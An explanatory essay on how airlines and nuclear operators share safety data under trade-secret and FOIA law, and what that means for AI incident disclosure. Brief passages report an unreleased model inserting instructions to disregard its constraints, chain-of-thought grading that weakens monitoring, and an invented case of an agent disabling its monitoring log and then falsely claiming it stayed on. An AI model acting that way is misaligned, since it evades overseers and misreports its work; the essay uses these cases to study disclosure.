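# How other industries share safety information while protecting trade secrets, and whether their arrangements suit AI

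## What counts as safety information, and what counts as a trade secret?

Companies that run dangerous equipment or sell risky products usually learn about the dangers first. Safety information is knowledge of hazards, failures, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), test results or protective measures that could help someone prevent harm. Some of it is also valuable to competitors. Airlines, nuclear operators, offshore drillers, chemical makers, drug and device companies and car makers have all had to settle who may see which information, sometimes by agreement among themselves and sometimes because a legislature or court decided for them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to address this question only recently.

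A case from September 2026 shows why safety information is hard to separate from trade secrets. An AI model can hold only so much text at once, so on a long task it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Constantin (2026) reported in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI had found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added unauthorised instructions, including some to disregard its constraints. The company disclosed this fault and five others when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any rival that trains models to work this way would want to know why it happened. A full answer would cover the tasks the model practised on, how OpenAI scored its work and what the company changed afterwards. Those details would help the rival look for the same fault in its own model, but they would also show how OpenAI trains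 models for long tasks.

### Trade secrets and confidential business information

The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gave companies a right to sue in federal court over stolen secrets. The applicable definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, designs, methods, procedures and computer code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, makes actual secrecy a separate element.

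Trade secret law protects less than the word "secret" suggests. A rival may lawfully take a product apart to work out how it functions, or arrive at the same idea independently. But an owner can tell a secret to someone who accepts a duty to keep it, and can sue if that person passes it on. Without that rule, companies could hardly share sensitive knowledge under contract.

The definition of a trade secret makes no exception for information about danger. Suppose a chemical maker keeps a record of the reaction conditions that caused small explosions in its laboratory. The record has value because a rival who had it could skip the same failed experiments, so if the maker guards it, it is both a trade secret and safety information. Information about an ordinary product defect is a weaker candidate for trade secret protection. The maker benefits from secrecy mainly because customers would otherwise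 stop buying, and a rival would learn nothing about how to make a better product, though a lawyer could reply that the rival would profit from advertising the defect.

Confidential business information, a wider class than trade secrets, is commercial information that a company has given to a government body and that the law lets that body withhold from the public. It includes trade secrets that a company hands to a regulator. It can also include commercial facts that may not meet the definition of a trade secret, such as the fact that an oil refinery has applied for an exemption from a rule.

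### Exemption 4 before and after 2019

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request records from US federal agencies. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company if that information is privileged or confidential.

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2016 statute. The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption traces this meaning to a 1983 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The ruling limited the term to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes and devices for making goods. In 2001 the same court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they concern the finished product rather than how the manufacturer makes it.

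Most disputes concern the exemption's other category. Information in that category must be commercial, and a federal district court held in 2013 that embarrassment or damage to a company's reputation does not by itself make a record commercial. The agency must also have obtained the information from someone outside the federal government. In 1969 a court refused to apply the exemption to hearing-aid test results because government staff had run the tests on government equipment. A regulator that does its own testing therefore has little basis in Exemption 4 for withholding the results. The rule is less clear when officials comment on a company's data. In 2021 a court let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its comments on an aircraft maker's submissions because readers could have used them to work out the company's information.

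The word "confidential" has caused the most trouble, because Congress did not define it. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Courts applied that test for 45 years, although from 1992 the D.C. Circuit applied it only to information that companies had to submit, and protected voluntary submissions more readily.

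The Supreme Court discarded the test in 2019, in a case about grocery shops. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of figures on how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the payment figures. The trial judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, took over the appeal and won in the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the justices used the ordinary meaning "confidential" had in 1966, which was private or secret. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and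 actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

Before 2019, anyone who wanted to withhold a record had to persuade a judge that releasing it would do real damage. Now the evidence is whether the company restricts access to the record, marks it as confidential and makes people sign agreements before they read it, all of which the company can arrange for itself. An accident record that would be useless to any competitor can now qualify if it counts as commercial and the company has always kept it private.

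Legal protection for confidential business records has limits. Several courts have held that companies lose any claim to confidentiality for a kind of record if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish it. Congress has also barred agencies from withholding records unless the agencies can foresee harm from release, but judges disagree about what counts as harm. The federal appeals court in New York and the district court in Washington look for damage to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the 1974 test. A federal court in northern California decided that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, and under that interpretation the requirement adds almost nothing.

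A regulator who wants to publish information may be legally barred from doing so. Exemption 4 only permits withholding, but the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids officials to release much of the same material without legal authority. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit treated the Act as covering at least everything in the exemption. The exemption has since grown, and it is unsettled whether the Act still covers all of it.

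### Who needs the information, and why companies keep it back

Exemption 4 concerns only information that passes from a company through an agency to the public. Safety information has four possible audiences, who can use it in different ways. Competitors can check their own products for the same fault. A trusted third party, a body that holds and analyses companies' data but is neither their competitor nor their regulator, can compare many companies' reports and find a pattern that no single company would notice. A regulator can order a repair or stop sales. Members of the public can avoid the product or sue over it, and outside experts among them can check the company's account.

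That last use needs more detail than a bare announcement provides. OpenAI once published an account of how it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. OpenAI concluded that the error had probably had little effect. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the error alone would have caused, so disclosure worked in the company's favour.

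Information shared with one audience can also reach another. A regulator's files may reach a newspaper, and a plaintiff's lawyer may demand whatever a company told its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to regulators. The Forum is an industry body, and its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would gain from legal protection. Its advice on remedies is therefore not neutral, but its members are well placed to know what discourages them from sharing. The brief names competitive disadvantage, legal liability and regulatory penalties. Damage to reputation is another deterrent.

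A remedy for one of these concerns may do nothing for another. A company worried about competition can leave out technical detail, share it only with people who do not compete with it, or limit by contract how recipients use the information. The Forum's members have such an agreement, which lets them use what they receive only for a set list of safety and security purposes.

None of that reassures a company that fears a lawsuit. A plaintiff rarely cares about the design itself and mostly wants proof that the company knew of a danger, and when. A rule that keeps candid internal reviews out of court would help, but American judges have not been consistent about one. In 1987 a federal court accepted a "self-evaluative" privilege as grounds for withholding under Exemption 4. In 1993 another refused to let a power company raise a similar claim because the company had already lost on it in a state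 court.

Only the authority that imposes penalties can promise to waive them, and it gives up some of its power to punish when it does. Damage to a company's reputation is harder to prevent. De-identification (removing details that would show which person or company a report came from) solves most of the problem among engineers, who need the lesson but not the name. With the public, disclosure may be right to damage a company's reputation, because customers who hear of a danger and go elsewhere are behaving sensibly. A legislature can at least require every company to report, so that companies that report honestly do not seem more dangerous than the others.

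Companies do not have to reveal why they withhold information, and trade secrecy is the most respectable reason to give. Under the 1974 test, a judge could examine a claim of competitive harm and reject it, as the judge in the grocery case did. Since 2019, judges have had less to examine. Outsiders cannot infer the reason from a company's silence either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks about an incident involving a German wiki filled by AI agents before the company confirmed it. OpenAI may have delayed to protect a method, to wait for lawyers, or because it did not yet understand what had happened.

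### One incident report, field by field

The following report is invented, and so is the company.

- Company name: Larkfield.
- What happened: In an internal test, an AI agent had to repair faulty software. In 38 of 5,000 runs it switched off the activity log that Larkfield uses to monitor it, finished the repair and then stated that the log had been on throughout. Nobody outside the company suffered any harm.
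- Cause: During training, Larkfield scored the agent partly on speed. Logging slowed the agent down, so it earned higher scores by turning the log off.
- Fix: Larkfield moved the log to a computer that the agent cannot reach, and removed every run with a missing log from the training data. In 5,000 new runs the fault did not recur.
- Design detail: The exact weight of speed in the score, the source and number of the practice tasks, the order of the training stages, and the computing power that each stage took.

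The table marks which audience needs which field. The entries are a judgement about this one case.

| Field | Competitors | Trusted third party | Regulator | Public | Commercial value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Cause | In outline | Yes | Yes | In outline | Grows with the detail |
| Fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | In outline | Some |
| Design detail | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | High |
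| Company name | No | Yes, to ask questions, then removes it | Yes | Yes, if they use the product | None as know-how |

A rival learns nothing about building models from Larkfield's name, so removing it protects the company from lawsuits and bad press but hardly at all from competition. Removing the design detail does protect it from competition. If Larkfield keeps that detail secret, it fits the 2016 definition of a trade secret, and probably the narrower one under Exemption 4 as well, since it describes how the company makes its product. The account of what happened is more like the information about the airbag's performance. It is unlikely to be a trade secret in a regulator's files, though the regulator might still be able to withhold it as confidential commercial information.

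The fix has two parts. Any competitor can adopt the first, moving the log to another computer, without learning anything about Larkfield's methods. The second, changing the training data, reveals a little about how the company prepares that data.

People will argue most over the field that gives the cause. It could say briefly that the scoring rewarded speed and logging took time, and a rival can act on that without learning much else. But if the fault appears only when speed makes up more than a fifth of the score, the useful warning is that figure, which is part of Larkfield's recipe. How often AI faults are like this depends on the kind of knowledge involved. When they are, a trusted third party could hold the figure in confidence, ask the other companies for theirs, and tell each one only whether its own setting is in the dangerous range, which a published report can't do.

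## How do competing airlines pool safety data?

US airlines have used a trusted third party of this kind since 2007. They send flight data and staff reports to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that manages a research centre for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MITRE shows each airline how it compares with the industry without naming any competitor. The FAA both regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control, so some of the hazards in the data are ones it created.

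Competing airlines pool safety data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It grew out of older programmes in which individual pilots, and then their employers, agreed to record what went wrong on ordinary flights.

### The older programmes

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics report hazards and their own mistakes in confidence. NASA runs the system, so people do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, their regulator, and a regulation forbids the FAA to use the reports in enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the procedure in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Specialists read each report and pass on urgent warnings. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying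 details and add the result to a public database that goes back to 1988.

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) works inside a single airline and allows more follow-up. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can report the deviation to a committee of airline managers, union representatives and an FAA official. The committee accepts the report if the pilot filed it promptly, gave enough detail, broke any rule by accident and was not grossly negligent. It excludes reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsehood. Nobody may discipline the pilot on the basis of an accepted report, but the pilot must complete any retraining that the committee recommends. However, according to the FAA's *Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information as Protected* (2003), officials who learn of a violation from a report may open a separate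 investigation, so long as they do not use the report as evidence.

In *DOT IG ASAP Needs Work*, Trautvetter (2009) reported that the Department of Transportation's (DOT) inspector general had found the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) open to inconsistent use and abuse. The inspector general wanted the FAA to stress that the programme was not an amnesty and to build a central database of every airline's reports.

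In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline downloads the data its aircraft record on routine flights and searches them for safety problems. It doesn't rely on anyone to report a mistake, and it can find events the crew never noticed. When the FAA published *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), participating airlines let FAA staff look at the trend analyses but not take anything off the premises, because they feared disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

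### One landing, from the recorder to a safety measure

Suppose a jet comes in to land too high and too fast, which pilots call an unstable approach. It could run off the end of the runway, but it stops in time and the passengers notice nothing.

The aircraft has recorded its speed, height and rate of descent, and the airline's analysts find the approach after the airline downloads the data. The captain may also file an ASAP report, which could include details missing from the flight data, such as a controller keeping the aircraft high until late. At this stage, the airline holds the flight data, and the ASAP committee has read any report the captain filed.

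The airline next removes the names of the crew and the company from both and sends the data to MITRE under a signed agreement. MITRE strips out details such as the aircraft's tail number. It can then combine the recorder data with the radar track, the weather and any controller's report, so that an analyst can study the same flight using several sources. FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines would not share sensitive data until these protections existed, and that MITRE's research centre offered a neutral place to hold the data safe from disclosure.

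An airline still owns the data it sends. According to ASIAS, other members cannot access the data directly, and nobody may use it punitively or for any purpose other than finding, monitoring and reducing safety problems that affect the whole system. MITRE has no commercial interest in the data.

The unstable approach in our example becomes part of a benchmark, an industry-wide rate that members can look up on a private website. If the airline has three unstable approaches per thousand landings and the benchmark is one, its safety managers have a reason to look at their training and procedures. They learn this without seeing any rival's figure. However, PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear.

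If the rate is high at every airline, the cause may be the airport or the way controllers direct traffic. An executive board decides whether MITRE may study the question. The board includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, so the companies that supply the data help decide which questions it is used to study. The findings go to a joint industry and government group. For airlines, this is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which can adopt a "safety enhancement", such as new training or a change to a procedure.

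ASIAS's published history includes a 2020 study of unstable approaches by private and business aircraft, which led to a briefing that reminded crews to watch their speed and height. A more substantial result came at Denver, where ASIAS analysts helped a joint team assess the risk of collision between aircraft landing on parallel runways. In 2022, after a decade of work on the problem, the airport adopted an approach path set at a slight angle to keep the aircraft apart.

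The table shows who can see the information at each level.

| Information | The airline it came from | Other airlines | FAA | NTSB | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to NASA, de-identified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ASAP report | Yes | Combined figures only | Its member of the committee | Combined figures, if the ASIAS board agrees | Only summaries that the FAA chooses to release |
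| Routine flight-recorder data | Yes | Combined figures only | What the airline chooses to show | Combined figures, if the ASIAS board agrees | No |
| ASIAS benchmarks and studies | Yes | Yes, if members | A small number of staff | If the ASIAS board agrees | Rarely |

### The legal shield and its limits

Congress dealt with the airlines' fear of disclosure in 1996. The statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, forbids the FAA to disclose safety or security information that someone has provided voluntarily, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", once the agency has made certain findings. Any other federal agency that receives the information from the FAA is under the same ban. The FAA wrote the detailed rules in 2001, as Part 193 of its regulations. Under section 193.7, which the online Code of Federal Regulations prints as *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the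 agency must find that:

1. the person or company provides the information voluntarily;
2. the information relates to safety or security;
3. disclosure would discourage people from providing information of that type;
4. receiving it helps the FAA to carry out its safety and security responsibilities;
5. withholding it is consistent with those responsibilities.

The FAA makes these findings for a whole programme, then refuses any freedom of information request for anything the programme collects. This protection is simpler and stronger than Exemption 4, which might not cover a pilot's account of a mistake.

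Several newspapers commented on the draft rule. Some commenters said that it would let the industry hide safety problems, and that the FAA should simply require airlines to hand over the information. The FAA replied that the public was losing nothing, since airlines were not supplying the information anyway, and that companies under a legal duty to report tend to report only what the rule requires. This reply is persuasive for ASAP, because no regulation can force a pilot to be candid about why he misread a chart. It is weaker for flight recorders, which measure airspeed the same way whether or not the law requires it, though an airline could still respond to a mandate by recording as little as the law allowed.

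Part 193 protects information that an airline or employee submits, but if the FAA learns of the same unstable approach from its own radar, the radar data is not protected. If someone subpoenas protected information, the FAA asks the airline or employee who submitted it about releasing it. Unless the FAA and the submitter both agree, the agency withholds the information until a court orders disclosure. The FAA may also publish de-identified summaries, for instance to warn other operators of a problem or to explain a new rule.

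More important for an airline's lawyers, the statute restrains only federal agencies and does not mention the airline's own copy. When the FAA proposed to protect ASAP reports, one commenter noted that ASAP had already been the subject of evidence disputes in civil lawsuits.

### Has pooling made flying safer?

CAST's record, which supporters of the system often cite, doesn't show how much sharing data improves safety. CAST began in 1997 with the aim of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years, and in autumn 2007 it reported a fall of 83%. ASIAS started that autumn, so it cannot have caused any of the fall. The older programmes may have helped, and so may CAST, which studied past crashes and promoted ways to prevent them. But airlines were also installing better warning equipment and retiring old aircraft. CAST also took shape soon after two disasters in 1996 that killed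 340 people. Fatal accidents are so rare that one or two alter the rate, so the decade after an unusually bad year will probably look better anyway.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reports that five of the 76 safety enhancements CAST had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. One of the five dealt with false warnings that a plane was about to hit the ground. Pilots in northern California had reported a growing number of these, and analysts used the pooled data to find other places where they happened often. Crews who hear many false warnings may hesitate at a real one. Five of 76 is a small share, but a single measure can prevent a crash, and prevented crashes cannot be counted. The following year CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident or incident to prompt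 them.

The 2013 audit also found gaps in the pooled data. The 44 participating airlines flew 95% of US airline operations, but ASIAS had flight-recorder data for only about 41%. It had none for some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline said it captured only 60 to 75% of its data each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

The auditors' main complaint was that the FAA's own inspectors, who oversee the airlines day to day, could not see the confidential data or trends drawn from them. Only about 70 FAA accounts had access, and they belonged mostly to people who managed ASIAS or sat on its committees. In the auditors' survey of inspectors and analysts, 216 of the 292 respondents who knew something about ASIAS said national trends would improve their oversight. In 2009 the FAA had promised to supply such trends by the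 end of 2010, but it later moved the date to December 2015.

FAA officials answered that nobody had intended the data for surveillance of airlines. The objection was reasonable, since airlines had joined on that understanding. An inspector who reads that a certain aircraft has a recurring fault will look harder at an airline that flies it, and the airline may feel that it is being scrutinised because it reported honestly. But the auditors were asking only for combined trends with the names removed, and inspectors are supposed to look harder at known faults. The NTSB had made a similar point about the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo. Colgan had no working flight-data programme of its own, and the board thought that it might have benefited from what other airlines knew about the same aircraft.

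The next audit, DOT Office of Inspector General (2021), found that ASIAS held data from 41 airlines, which according to the FAA flew 99% of airline operations, but that inspectors still had no access to national trends. The FAA agreed to all three of the audit's recommendations, as it had to all four in 2013.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was on a training flight, heading south over the Potomac along a charted path called Route 4. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below aircraft descending towards runway 33. Some helicopter pilots assumed that the route kept them clear of airliners, and the chart had no warning that it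 did not.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the board's account of the last few minutes before the collision. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He asked flight 5342, which was heading for runway 1, to switch to runway 33, and the crew agreed. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but the helicopter's radio did not pick up that word. The helicopter crew replied that they had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a common practice at the airport, and the controller approved. About 20 seconds before impact, he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone key, which blocked the words.

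The jet's collision-avoidance equipment announced that traffic was nearby. It can also issue a resolution advisory, a stronger alert that tells pilots to climb or descend, but its designers suppressed that alert below 900 feet to avoid nuisance warnings. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard died.

Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport. In April 2024 a pilot reported through NASA's system that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his aircraft and that controllers had given no warning. He suggested better separation from helicopters along the river.

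The pooled airline data showed the danger much less clearly. ASIAS had used resolution advisories to identify some risk near bridges upriver and downriver of the airport. Closer in, where aircraft flew lower, the equipment issued no such advisories, and about half of the airliners using the airport did not record milder alerts. Comparison with other airports was misleading. Washington had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports, so a safety manager who looked only at that measure would have concluded that it was safer than most. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month but had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

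The FAA had better evidence from its own radar. One of its systems showed airliners and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters may have been routine, with one pilot watching the other aircraft, but a second system showed helicopters on the river routes within 500 feet of an airliner five to six times a month. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights went above the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had not used the second system to look for close encounters before the accident. The first system flagged 874 events around the airport over three years, but FAA reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near collision.

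Controllers at the airport had already recognized the danger. In 2013 an airliner and a military helicopter came close to each other near the site of the later collision. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* says that one such incident, in which the aircraft were less than 200 feet apart, led controllers to form a working group on helicopters. The group asked the FAA to move or abolish Route 4. The FAA did neither, and members recalled hearing little about why. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it said "hotspots" were for hazards on the ground.

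In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB formally blames the FAA for placing the helicopter route so close to the runway approach, failing to review routes and data regularly, and not acting on recommendations. It also faults the helicopter crew, the control tower and the Army. It lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

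Confidential pooling was not to blame for the FAA's inaction. The radar data were the government's own, so no promise to an airline prevented the agency from using them, and its controllers had proposed a remedy years earlier. The FAA did not need more reports from airlines to act.

Confidentiality did keep the evidence from other people who could have used it. The airlines had built the pool to learn from one another, but the aircraft most likely to hit theirs at Washington belonged to other operators. The Army was outside ASIAS, collected no flight data for safety purposes and had no near-miss reports from the area. Helicopter operators generally did not know that they were setting off alarms in airliners' cockpits. One changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that others might have done the same. PSA could not see the FAA's radar data on close encounters.

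It also made the system hard to check from outside. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only about specific airline accidents, needs the board's approval for each request and may not publish what it receives without permission. Even after a midair collision killed 67 people, the investigators saw only high-level summaries of the pilots' ASAP reports. Price (2026) told the NTSB's members in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters near the airport conflicted with its later ones, and investigators formed a separate group to sort out the data.

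Publication alone would not have solved the problem. The April 2024 report was public in NASA's database, but the database held only 33 reports of such close calls near the airport over 36 years, about one a year. Readers could not have learned from it that radar was showing several a month within 500 feet. The FAA's public list of near collisions was no more helpful, and the agency had stopped adding to it in 2021 because of a software change.

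The NTSB (2026) therefore asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of where such encounters happen, and notify everyone involved in a near collision or a resolution advisory while the data are still fresh. The database could run on radar and the position signals that aircraft broadcast, so anything airlines send to MITRE could stay confidential. With a standard count for every airport, an Army safety officer or a local newspaper could have seen how often helicopters and airliners came close at Washington, and asked the FAA why it had kept helicopter Route 4.

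## Why do nuclear operators open their plants to one another but keep the findings private?

American nuclear operators pool data, as airlines do, but they also let staff from other companies into their plants to watch crews at work, record problems and help decide each plant's score. They began doing this after an accident that lessons from an earlier near miss at another plant could have helped prevent.

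In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. The operators concluded from their instruments that the system was full and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The reactor was running at low power, and after about 20 minutes they worked out what had happened and stopped the leak. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had not done so by March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there made the same mistake at almost full power and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted.

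The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough, and told the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit, before the end of 1979. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. The members pay for it, and their chief executives sit on its board. Offshore drillers later tried to copy it.

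The utilities did this out of self-interest, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 gave operators abroad the same reason to cooperate, and in 1989 operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs its Atlanta centre.

### From the site visit to the insurance premium

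In a peer evaluation, experts from a company's own industry inspect it. INPO describes its current procedure in a chapter it wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews under WANO's rules, usually by 18 to 25 people, alternate with visits by a smaller INPO team.

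Before a visit, INPO staff study the plant's data and may observe the plant during a refuelling shutdown, when the workload is heaviest. On site, the team watches operators handle simulated emergencies. A full review also covers maintenance, training, fire protection and how managers lead. The team compares what it finds with standards that INPO has written with the industry and that often go beyond the regulations. Many of the visitors work at other plants, and they bring back what the host does better. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

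The team writes down each gap between the plant and the standard. The company replies with the corrections it promises to make, and the next team checks them. The plant also receives a score from 1 to 5. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines 1 as excellent and 5 as a substantially reduced margin of safety. At the time of the report, no plant had scored 5 for more than a decade. The utility's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting, often with comments that the team considers too subjective for the written report. An evaluator may sense that a crew has become complacent long before he can prove it, and he is more likely to say so in private.

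INPO's documents describe the score as private to the chief executive concerned, but other chief executives have been able to learn it. Scoring began in 1983, when INPO prepared indicators for every plant for its annual workshop of chief executives. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, reported in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's president showed the latest ratings at such meetings, with each utility named. If a company ignores its problems, INPO's head can raise them with the chief executive and then with the company's board. The company may also have to appear before INPO's board, which consists largely of other utilities' chief executives. INPO can suspend a company as a last resort, but had never done so by 2007.

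A bad evaluation also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, insures them against damage to their plants and against the cost of buying electricity when a plant is out of action. It receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay. A suspended utility would struggle to find insurance. However, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the insurers who covered utilities' liability to other people did not receive these reports.

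### Event reports, and what the regulator may see

Each evaluation covers one plant, but INPO also runs a network for sharing warnings like the one that never reached Three Mile Island. Members must report any significant event to INPO, within six business days for the most urgent and within 90 days for routine cases. INPO's staff look for events that could happen elsewhere and send out reports at four levels. The top two levels carry recommendations that every member must evaluate and act on, and later evaluation teams check whether each member has done so. The lower two only pass on lessons and trends.

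The NRC receives part of the industry's performance data and some of INPO's general reports, and its staff may observe an evaluation if the plant agrees. As of 1991, the NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's evaluation of the plant where they worked and record that they had done so. They could not keep or copy the report or base regulatory action on it, but they could still examine the same equipment and act on their own findings. When INPO finds something that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility. If the utility doesn't report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC hears of it.

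| Information | Other operators | NRC | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's evaluation of a plant | Not the details, though chief executives have seen scores | Inspectors could read it but not keep it, as of 1991 | No |
| INPO's event reports | Yes | Some, in confidence | No |
| Routine performance data | Yes | Part of the data | Only what the NRC publishes |
| Event reports that the law requires | Yes | Yes | Yes |

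GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections, although the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. The auditors were more worried that, about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice of a possible hazard because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. In one case, three plants had set a type of relief valve wrongly. The operators knew about it, and a determined outsider could have found the separate event reports, but nobody told the public that the NRC thought the fault might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

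### Peach Bottom

The best-known case of utilities acting against one of their own involved the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had known for some time that the plant was badly run. *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by TMIA, a citizens' group that monitors the state's nuclear plants, reports that INPO listed 431 shortfalls there. It also quotes a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to the utility's chairman more than a year before the plant closed, calling its standards "unacceptably low".

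The plant kept running until March 31, 1987, when the NRC ordered the utility to shut it down. A tip had led the regulator to discover that control-room operators were sleeping on night shifts. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that they had been doing so for at least five months.

INPO then pressed much harder. It called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and on January 11, 1988, Pate sent the utility another letter, with recommendations. The utility's president, John Austin, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on January 29, with a covering note saying that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) held managers at the plant and at headquarters responsible, as well as the operators.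 Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years.

INPO helped to force out the president of a large member company, which few trade bodies could do. But its earlier private warning, though accurate, had not worked. Its criticism had a visible effect only after the regulator had closed Peach Bottom and the affair had become a scandal. Peer pressure added to the force of the regulator's order, and there is little reason to think it could have replaced that order.

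### The fight over INPO's reports

In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on safety-related events at nuclear plants. INPO gave the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC not publish them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4, and the group sued, starting a case that lasted nine years.

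The 1974 *National Parks* test still applied. In 1986 a federal trial judge ruled for the NRC, reasoning that disclosure would make such reports harder to get. The following year an appeal panel sent the case back for evidence of how disclosure would make the reports worse.

INPO joined the case as a defendant, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990) sets out both sides' arguments. INPO and the NRC told the judge that the value of the reports lay less in the facts than in the explanations. They said INPO's staff encouraged people at a plant to think aloud about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, which nobody would do for publication. INPO also said that if its reports became public, it would stop giving them to the NRC and would resist any order to hand them over, though it did not threaten to stop writing them.

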